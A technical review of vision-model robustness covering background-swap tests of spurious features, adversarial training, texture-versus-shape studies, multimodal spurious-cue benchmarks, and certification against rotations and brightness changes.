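Tests of the newest general-purpose models mostly measure whether a model can identify the viewpoint, not whether an unusual viewpoint causes a recognition error. *Ultimate3D* (He, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of eight directions an object faced and whether the camera was above, below or level with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the direction correctly for 65.3 per cent of images, GPT-5.5 for 54.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 for 46.0 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. On camera height, which had three options, the three models scored between 57 and 62 per cent.

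Gemma 4, a smaller open model, improved from 44.9 to 73.9 per cent on direction after fine-tuning on images with evenly distributed poses. He and colleagues attribute the weakness to training data in which most objects face the camera. Alcorn and colleagues gave the same explanation for a different failure. But a model may recognise an overturned bus without identifying which way it faces, so low scores on direction don't show that odd poses still cause misclassification.

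Relating several views of one scene is also a separate skill. *Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models on 250 questions about scenes filmed by several cameras. People answered 82.0 per cent correctly, and the best model in that comparison answered 60.8 per cent correctly. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old.

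*AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for current models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including folding, jigsaws and three-dimensional views. Each kind has a standard and an out-of-distribution version.

| Model | Standard | Out of distribution | Odds under shift ÷ ordinary odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 0.38 |

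The drop ranges from 12 points for GPT-6 Astra to 23 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the last column, which applies the logic of effective robustness, suggests that GPT-6 Astra is not more robust than the others. The shift multiplies each model's odds of a correct answer by nearly the same factor, so all three lie close to a single line. GPT-6 Astra does better on the unfamiliar puzzles by about as much as its score on the standard ones would predict. Three models are too few to fit a reliable line, and the companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how unfamiliar the second set is to each model.

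## Experiments that test which features a model relies on

When a detector misses a pedestrian in fog, a spurious feature may be to blame. Perhaps most pedestrians in its training pictures stood on clear, sunlit streets, and the network learned to look for the street as well as the person. Surveys of many models can't settle this, because a fall in accuracy looks the same whatever its cause. At least three other explanations fit the failure:

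- The training data may contain too few pedestrians in fog for the network to learn how they look, even if it responds only to the person.
- The fog may have removed the information. If the pedestrian's pixels have nearly the same grey as the road, no network could pick them out.
- The label may be ambiguous. A dim shape on the verge could be a person or a post, and two annotators might disagree.

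These explanations call for different remedies. More foggy images would fix a shortage of examples, another sensor could supply missing information, and clearer labelling rules would reduce ambiguity. Only reliance on a spurious feature calls for training data in which that feature is no longer correlated with the label.

To test which features a model relies on, an experimenter changes one factor that does not determine the label and leaves the object unchanged. If the model's answer changes, the reason cannot be the object's appearance, visibility or label, because these are the same in both images. Changing the background is a better test than adding fog, because fog alters the object as well as its surroundings.

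A shortage of training examples remains a possible, though weaker, explanation for the failure, because the network may never have seen this object against this background. But a network that used only core features would not need to have seen that combination. Editing the image is a more serious concern, because a pasted object has unnatural edges that could cause errors. The test therefore needs a control image with the same editing flaws but a change that gives no information about the object's class.

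### A background swap, step by step

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such a test from ImageNet photographs. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has nine broad classes, including dog, insect and vehicle. Software cut out the objects, and the researchers removed badly cut ones from the test set by hand. Take a photograph of an insect on a leaf:

1. Classify the original photograph.
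2. Paste the insect onto the background of another insect photograph. The picture now has cut edges, but its background still suggests an insect.
3. Paste the same insect onto a background from a randomly chosen class.
4. Paste it onto a background from one particular wrong class, the same one for every insect.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks on all nine classes. Both were trained on the same number of images, one on the original photographs and the other on objects placed on random backgrounds.

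| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background from a fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Background without the object | 40.5% | 14.6% |

For the first network, pasting alone lowers accuracy by 12 points. Replacing a same-class background with a random one lowers it by another 20 points. This second drop, called the background gap, measures reliance on the background. Comparing the original photographs directly with the random-background images would have given a drop of 32 points and overstated the effect by 60 per cent.

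The second network has almost no background gap, so the pasted objects contain enough information to classify them about equally well on any background. It does worse on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue. On the pictures without an object, its accuracy is barely above the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

A shortage of training data explains at most part of the gap. The gap fell from 20 to 14 points with about four times as many training photographs, but it hardly changed across a separate series of training sets, the largest of which was sixteen times the size of the smallest. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why.

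These figures are averages over backgrounds. In a worst-case search, 87.5 per cent of the objects had at least one background that made the network predict the background's class.

### Backgrounds that fit the object less and less

Newer networks still depend on the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, CLIP and vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds after removing the original object from each and checking the result by eye. They then ranked the pairings by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class.

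Every model's accuracy fell between the best-matched and worst-matched pairings, by 9 to 19 points. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's position and size and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. It also remained after they controlled for visible seams in a separate sample of 30,000 images.

The result depends on how distance is measured. Distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings, or on CLIP's representation of class names, gave differently shaped curves. The steady decline therefore applies to similarity as image classifiers measure it, which may differ from people's sense of which backgrounds fit. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

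Bersch and colleagues also read off the class that each image patch supported in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many patches supported the correct class, and that class was among the network's top five guesses in 98.7 per cent of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the second guess, based partly on how tightly its supporting patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the images used to choose the rule. Lost information cannot explain these errors, but they were a minority of the added errors. Most of the decline in accuracy came from images in which few patches supported the correct class.

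### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues used background swaps and several other tests to check their theorem, which predicts that training against ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features. They tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255). They compared these with ordinarily trained versions of both architectures.

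| Test | What changes | Ten ℓ2 networks | Ten ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Class of the background | Larger gap than baseline in 9 | Larger gap in 5 |
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind a bird | Larger gap in 10 | Larger gap in 6 |
| RIVAL10, ten classes | Noise on the object or the background | Relative sensitivity to the object falls as the budget grows | Also falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M, 1,000 classes | Noise on core or other regions | Relative sensitivity to core regions falls as the budget grows | No consistent fall |

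On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9 per cent of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the same class as the object, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent. These losses are relative to each network's starting accuracy, which is fairer than comparing percentage points because adversarial training lowers accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the adversarially trained network scored 56.1 per cent and the ordinary one 75.8 per cent.

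Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which 95 per cent of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. In the test set, only half the pictures match bird and background in this way. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on this set, so the result reflects which information is easy to use from those features. In both background tests, the accuracy gap grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

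*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of 91.6 per cent on Waterbirds, but only 70.8 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background. GroupDRO, which gives extra weight in training to whichever combination has the highest loss, reached 91.6 per cent on the worst combination without any new pictures. This helps to rule out poorly visible birds and unclear labels as explanations for the ordinary network's errors. Generating new backgrounds around the same birds, and training the network to represent those versions alike, raised worst-combination accuracy only slightly, to 92.5 per cent.

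The noise tests add random noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compare the two losses in accuracy. The smaller the loss from noise on the object relative to the loss from noise elsewhere, the less the network relies on the object. This is weaker evidence than a background swap provides, because noise is itself a pixel change and adversarial training alters a network's response to it. Moayeri and colleagues normalised the measure to allow for that. They suggest that the ℓ∞ result differs between the two datasets because of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, many backgrounds are similar, so a smaller perturbation can make a background indicate the wrong class than with ten very different classes.

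Moayeri and colleagues also compared ObjectNet, whose photographs break the usual links between objects and their surroundings, with ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave those links in place. All the networks kept roughly the same share of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share than the baselines on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks a spurious correlation.

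This conclusion is too strong. ObjectNet also varies rotation and viewpoint, so unfamiliar views of the object could cause the extra loss. Comparing the share of ordinary accuracy that each model keeps also does not fully correct for differences in that accuracy. If a shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by 0.6, a model with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy keeps 88 per cent of it, while a model with 60 per cent keeps 79 per cent. Part of the extra loss on ObjectNet may therefore reflect lower ordinary accuracy. By the same reasoning, there may be a small benefit on ImageNet-C even though the share kept there is constant.

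The background swaps are the best evidence, and they support the claim well for ℓ2 training. At an ℓ2 budget of 5, the larger Wide ResNet-50 had a background gap 50% larger than the baseline's, and five more architectures showed the same tendency at a budget of 3. For ℓ∞ training, which is more common, five or six networks out of ten fit the claim, which is close to what chance would give. Some ℓ∞ networks even relied on backgrounds less than the baseline did, which the 2026 refinement by Wang and colleagues allows for. At the least, pixel training does not fix background reliance. Xiao and colleagues had already found in 2020 that it did not reduce the background gap.

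### A spurious cue that helps against attack

A spurious feature can protect a network against pixel attacks. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the CIFAR-10 photographs, making most pictures from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They varied the share of pictures whose tint matched their class, up to 95%, and trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way. The test pictures had the same tints in the same proportions.

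Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate, and the advantage was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. The advantage grew because the tint is too large for an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 to undo. It raises one colour channel by a quarter of its range, or about 64 brightness levels, which is eight times that limit. The attacker can disguise many details of the object, but the tint still rules out half the classes. Making pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

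This fits the background results and the theorem's account of large spurious features. The tint always matched the class in this experiment, so the experiment did not measure the harm of relying on the tint. The cue was also artificial, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated the comparison with ImageNet-9 backgrounds and adversarially trained networks. In nearly all cases, backgrounds that matched the class raised accuracy more under attack than on clean pictures.

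### From texture to shape

Other work seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it shows that adversarial training moves networks towards features that people use. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the cue conflict test for convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A program repaints a picture of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. People tend to answer "cat", while the networks of that time mostly answered "elephant".

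Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran this test on three architectures, each with and without adversarial training. Of the images that the networks classified by either shape or texture, ordinary networks classified about 25 per cent by shape, and adversarially trained ones about 67 per cent. They also removed shape or texture from ordinary photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly.

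| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (ℓ2 budget of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses shape over texture | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Accuracy on pure black-and-white images | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy on pictures cut up and scrambled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 56.9% | 48.8% |

Relying more on shape did not make the models more robust in general. On ImageNet-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy for ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet and raised it only for AlexNet, the oldest of the three.

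Later researchers found flaws in the cue-conflict test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the repainted images carry over colours and fragments of outline from the texture picture. The texture also covers the background, which gives it more area than the shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) measured the effect of that imbalance by fading the background to white, and found that a ResNet-50's preference for texture fell linearly as it faded. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

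Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time and measured what share of its accuracy a network kept. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent after they smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they shuffled the picture in a 3-by-3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28 per cent with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts. People kept 76 per cent with the 6-by-6 grid. The network therefore depended mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 per cent on the 6-by-6 grid, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent.

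This criticism does not overturn the effect of adversarial training, because the silhouettes and scrambled pictures of Chen and colleagues are suppression tests too and show the same change. The effect is also compatible with greater reliance on backgrounds, because the distinction between shape and texture is separate from the one between object and background. Small pixel changes can alter fine patterns such as fur, but they can hardly alter coarse ones such as an animal's outline or a broad stretch of blue water. Training that discourages reliance on fine patterns would therefore favour both the outline and the water. The misleading background in the cue-conflict pictures consists of fine texture, so a network can ignore it and still rely on a lake in a photograph.

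Both sets of experiments included ResNet-50s trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Evidence from the networks' filters is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training made the filters of AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother on average, which would block fine detail, but made those of ResNet-50 slightly rougher. The reconciliation is therefore a plausible inference from separate experiments. A direct test would swap a background's fine detail and its broad colours separately.

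A model that shifts from relying on texture to relying on shape has not necessarily shifted from spurious to core features. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and texture may be the feature that determines the label when the task is to tell some materials or species apart.

### Paired scenes for multimodal models

Models that answer questions about pictures have no fixed list of classes, and outsiders rarely know their training data, so researchers can't look up which features correlated with which labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's errors instead. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. GPT-4o then attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those attributions.

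For each accepted error, the researchers wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. If an umbrella had made the model answer that it was raining, both scenes would be sunny, but only one would contain an umbrella. An image generator drew ten pictures of each scene, and people checked that they matched the descriptions. A question stayed in the final set, SpuriVerse, if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature than on those without it. This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature.

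On the original pictures, the best of the fifteen models scored 37.9 per cent, below the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0 per cent on the original pictures, 50.0 per cent on the generated pictures with the feature, and 85.5 per cent on randomly chosen questions from the same sources. All fifteen models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

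The comparison isolates the suspected feature less well than a background swap does, because the generator makes each picture from scratch and the people, light and composition change along with the umbrella. The filter also lets in some false positives. With ten pictures on each side, a 30-point difference is three pictures. If a model were right half the time on both sides, chance would produce a difference at least that large in the required direction about 13 per cent of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a difference about a third of the time. Since 64 per cent of the candidates passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of the set, but it may explain a fair number of individual questions.

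Some of the errors that Yang and colleagues include, such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person, are also better explained by visual resemblance. The model may have missed a subtle difference rather than relied on a feature that merely accompanied the answer.

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on spurious features that did not appear in training, but its overall performance fell by 14 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model learned to use the whole scene, but it may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which would be another shortcut. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. That is about the level of guessing, so the warning may only have steered the model away from the most obvious answer.

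### Editing one feature of a driving scene

Image-editing models can now change a chosen feature of an existing picture and leave most of the rest in place. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, used one to test networks for a simulated car, a campus rover and a Mars rover. Each test starts from a requirement, for example that the car must not accelerate when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. Their method, SeFaR, then works in rounds:

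1. Take 100 pictures in which the condition holds and the network behaves correctly.
2. Choose a feature that is irrelevant to the requirement, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and have the editing model produce ten variants of each picture.
3. Run the network on the 1,000 variants and collect those that violate the requirement.
4. Have a vision-language model describe how each failing picture differs from its original, and group similar descriptions.
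5. Use the most common differences, such as "blue", as the features to edit in the next round.

Painting the vehicle green led to violations in 39.7 per cent of variants, painting it blue in 11.3 per cent, and turning it into a truck in 10.5 per cent. Colour suits this test because it has no bearing on whether the car should accelerate. The difference between green and blue is also a partial control. The same editor made both changes, so a general sensitivity to edited images would not explain why green caused more than three times as many violations.

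Changing the whole background is a less precise test. For the requirement not to steer left from the leftmost lane, 90.3 per cent of such variants failed. Narrower edits caused far fewer failures, at 29.1 per cent for lighting and 26.7 per cent for traffic-light poles. Changing both raised the failure rate to 51.3 per cent, and Mozumder and colleagues describe such combinations as amplifying the weakness. If the two edits caused failures independently, 48 per cent of variants would fail, so most of the increase can be explained without an interaction between them. A green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle in general, at 25.5 per cent.

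To check the labels, the researchers used separate classifiers to test whether each variant still showed the condition, such as a vehicle close ahead. The classifiers found the condition in 93.4 per cent of variants on average. For the driving and campus pictures, they are only about 95 to 97 per cent accurate, so some of the apparent losses are probably classifier errors. Even if all the losses were real, they would be far too few to explain the failures with green vehicles.

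The researchers checked realism less rigorously, only by looking at examples. The driving network had learned from a simulator, but many of the starting pictures came from image generators. Replacing a whole background may also change the picture's style, which could contribute to the very high failure rates for background edits. A control in which the editor redraws the scene without changing its content, similar to the same-class background in ImageNet-9, would measure how much the style change contributes.

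The overall failure rate of 16.3 per cent excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round, including four driving requirements tested with new backgrounds. It therefore describes these networks' weak spots rather than their average behaviour.

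## Training and certification: does protection against one kind of change carry over to the other?

The usual remedy for failures found by a search is to train on them. A developer who has trained a model against pixel attacks or rain still needs to know whether that training also protects against other changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width. They compared ordinary training and ℓ∞ adversarial training with two methods that train on rotated and shifted images. One applies a random rotation and shift to every training image. The other, worst-of-ten, tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, so training takes about six times as long.

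The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "grid" columns again count an image as misclassified if any grid point causes an error.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Random | Grid | ImageNet, clean | Random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
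| Worst-of-ten | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised worst-case accuracy under combined rotations and shifts by only 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. On MNIST, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent. The shifts caused this drop. With shifts alone, ℓ∞ training lowered worst-case accuracy from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent, while with rotations alone, accuracy stayed at 71 to 72 per cent.

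A gradient-based search over angle and offset would have been misleading on both datasets. On MNIST, it left the ℓ∞-trained network with 81.2 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one with 79.8 per cent, so pixel training would have looked harmless. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 33.2 and 62.7 per cent, so pixel training would have looked very harmful, although both networks can be made to fail on almost every image.

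Training on the rotations and shifts themselves worked much better, though on ImageNet, training on random ones raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10. Training on the worst of ten random ones raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. But the gain depended on how the empty corners of a rotated picture were filled. Engstrom and colleagues normally used black. Accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black corners and tested with mirrored image content there, or the other way round.

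### Attacks that training did not include

Pixel training does better against some other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one or two attacks. They set aside six attacks for testing: ℓ1 perturbations, smooth warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The fog attack optimises a cloud pattern over the photograph, and the snow attack optimises the brightness and direction of the flakes.

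Since the attacks differ in strength, Kang and colleagues score a network against each one relative to the best that direct training can achieve:

score = 100 × (network's accuracy, summed over six attack strengths) ÷ (best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same strengths)

A score of 100 therefore means the network does as well as one trained on the attack. The table gives budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

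| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Mean score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, budgets 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Protection does carry over, giving about half the benefit of direct training. Beyond a budget of 8, however, more ℓ∞ training improves the ℓ∞ score but makes the network worse against everything else, so someone who ran only the usual ℓ∞ test would choose the wrong network.

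ℓ2 training improved the score substantially against all the unseen attacks except fog. One plausible reason is size. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 2,400 allows a typical change of about 6 levels per value, and fog lightens whole regions by far more. Most of the other unseen attacks also resemble pixel attacks more than they resemble a scene search. Gradients guide them, and several control a separate adjustment at each pixel or small block. This may be why Kang and colleagues found transfer where Engstrom and colleagues, whose attack has three parameters, found almost none.

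### Training on learned weather

No formula turns a photograph of a clear street into one of the same street in snow, so Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, trained a generative network to make the change, using unlabelled photographs taken in both conditions. The trained network is a function G(x, δ), where x is a photograph and the two to eight numbers in δ select one version of the snow. They then trained the classifier with the min–max method of adversarial training, replacing x + δ with G(x, δ).

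The main test used pictures of traffic signs with six levels of bad conditions, from 0 (none) to 5. The generator learned from levels 0 and 2, and the classifier trained on labelled pictures from level 0 only. The two rival methods also received labelled pictures from level 2, which gave them an advantage. The table shows accuracy at level 5.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Pixel adversarial training | Training with the learned generator |
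|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

Training against pixel-level perturbations helped in haze, made little difference in snow and hurt in the other two conditions. The generator helped in all four, as well as in conditions more severe than any it had learned from. It also helped on new datasets. A generator that had learned darkening from one collection of traffic signs raised accuracy on dark pictures in another from 47.6 to 73.0 per cent. Combining two generators, one for brightness and one for contrast, raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers with both changes from 13.6 to 49.9 per cent.

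But in all these tests, the generator had learned the same kind of change that the classifier later faced, so the tests don't show whether training on snow helps in rain. It may not, since Alcorn and colleagues found that retraining on unusual poses helped much less with new objects than with familiar ones. The comparison with AugMix, a rival method that mixes randomly edited copies of each image, is also unreliable. AugMix scored between 0.56 and 1.10 per cent on three ImageNet-C corruptions, where guessing among the 50 classes would give 2 per cent, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

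Random sampling generally worked better than following gradients for choosing δ, the opposite of what researchers find for pixel attacks. Engstrom and colleagues' experience with gradients over a few parameters suggests why.

### Does scene training protect the pixels?

There is less evidence on whether training on more varied images protects against pixel-level attacks, but it mostly suggests that it does not. Kang and colleagues tested several networks trained on more varied images but not on attacked ones. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score from 15.8 to 28.6 against fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but only from 2.7 to 6.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. Training on about a billion extra photographs raised a larger network's mean score against the unseen attacks from 13.4 to 19.0 and its ℓ∞ score from 2.5 to 3.0. By comparison, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of a single brightness level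 gave a score of 46.4.

AugMix edits finished photographs, so it only roughly approximates scene variation. Web-scale training comes closer because the photographs differ in every scene parameter at once. CLIP was trained this way but has almost no resistance to pixel attacks, and in the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, fine-tuning it against such attacks gave it no general protection against natural change. The separation between the two kinds of protection that Engstrom and colleagues saw in small networks has therefore persisted in much larger ones.

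A likely explanation is that scene training only adds images that scenes can produce, which are a small fraction of all possible images, while pixel attacks create images outside that set.

### What a pixel certificate covers

All these figures come from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. A certificate rules this out, but only for the images it covers, usually those in a norm ball.

Such a proof covers almost no rotation. In a 32-by-32 picture with a sharp edge between the values 20 and 220, 16 pixels from the centre, a one-degree rotation moves the edge sideways by 0.28 pixels. Software computes the new pixel values by interpolation, blending neighbouring pixels according to their distance, so a pixel beside the edge changes by about 0.28 × 200 = 56 levels. That is seven times a budget of 8/255. A rotation of about 0.14 degrees is enough to exceed the budget at this edge.

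A ball enlarged to 56 levels would cover the full degree, but would also include images that have lost every detail with a contrast below 112 levels.

Testing many rotation angles does not prove that a network is correct at every angle in the range. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tests a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. A network that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still be wrong in between. Testing every case is possible only for discrete changes, such as shifts by whole pixels.

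### Certifying a change in brightness

Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, adds the change to the network as an extra first layer. The input to the enlarged network is no longer an image but the parameters of the change, and existing verification programs can then work with a small ball of parameters. For brightness b and contrast c, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the layer computes

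g(x, b, c) = min( max( (1 + c) · x + b, 0 ), 1 )

The minimum and maximum keep the result between black and white. They are easy to build from the units that networks already use.

Suppose a toy detector sees two pixels, a lane marking with brightness p and the road beside it with brightness q, and reports a marking when p − q − 0.1 is positive. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the score is 0.1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.05 can darken the marking to 0.55 and brighten the road to 0.45, which lowers the score to zero. The detector then misses the marking, so it cannot be certified for this input at a radius of 0.05 or more.

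A change in brightness changes both pixels by the same amount, so the score stays at 0.1 until one of them reaches black or white. Above b = 0.4 the paint is already white and only the road gets brighter, so the score is 0.5 − b. The same happens in reverse for darkening. The answer is therefore provably constant for every b between −0.5 and 0.5, a range ten times as wide as the one the pixel certificate covers.

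The advantage was larger in real networks, where Mohapatra and colleagues obtained certificates about 100 to 1,000 times as large as those from converting the same change into a pixel ball. Splitting the parameter range and verifying each piece separately enlarged the certificates by another 100 to 300 per cent.

### Certifying a rotation

Rotation is harder because each pixel follows its own curve as the angle changes. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, handle this with a system called DeepG, which encloses each curve between two straight lines. They illustrate it with one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees):

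1. Rotate the image by a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Find the line that stays below all the samples and as close to them as possible. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. The curve may dip below this line between samples. Use a limit on how fast the curve can change to bound the largest dip, here 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
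4. Lower the line by the sum of the two. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the curve at every angle.

DeepG computes an upper line for the pixel's value by the same steps. A verification program then checks that the network gives the right answer for every image whose pixel values lie between their lower and upper lines. The older interval method uses a constant lower bound, which could be no higher than 0.44 even at angles where the pixel's value is 0.98. On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, the interval method certified 7.1 per cent of the correctly classified images, while DeepG certified 87.8 per cent.

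DeepG was slow, and later work has mostly made it faster or tightened its bounds. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports bounds about 40 per cent closer together on MNIST. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's iterative steps with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. For CIFAR-10 rotations, this cut the time per image from 2,390 seconds on a CPU to 1.9 seconds on a GPU. Certified accuracy in the next table is the share of all test images that the network provably classifies correctly at every angle in the range.

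| Dataset | Rotation | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.0% |

The first two rows use 100 images each, so the 65 per cent figure has a standard error of about 5 points. The third row uses 10,000 images and a network from Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022). *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, their paper, was the first to use deterministic geometric certificates in training and the first to verify a self-driving network against geometric changes. On TinyImageNet, only a small minority of images can still be certified.

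The amount of computation required is a second barrier. Cohen and colleagues covered a 20-degree rotation range with 20 one-degree intervals, but they needed 100 small squares to cover shifts of up to one pixel in two directions. At ten pieces per parameter, eight parameters would need 100 million pieces.

### Pixel training makes scene proofs easier

Balunović and colleagues also compared ways of training an MNIST network to withstand shifts of up to 2 pixels, and their results make it less clear that the two kinds of robustness are separate.

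| Training | Images on which a random attack succeeded | Certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Random shifts and ℓ∞ adversarial | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Pixel training alone barely reduced the attack's success, as the work of Engstrom and colleagues would suggest. Adding it to training on shifts raised the certified share by 30 points but lowered the attack's success by only 3. The certified share rose more because the verification program has to consider every image between the lines, including many that no shift produces. These images differ from real shifted images by something like pixel noise, and a network that ignores such noise is easier to verify. Most of the 30-point gain is therefore probably due to easier verification, with a much smaller gain in robustness to shifts.

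### Smoothing over the parameter

Verification programs have to follow the bounds through every layer, which is difficult for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The usual version adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the noise to the transformation parameter instead, which made certification feasible for ImageNet models.

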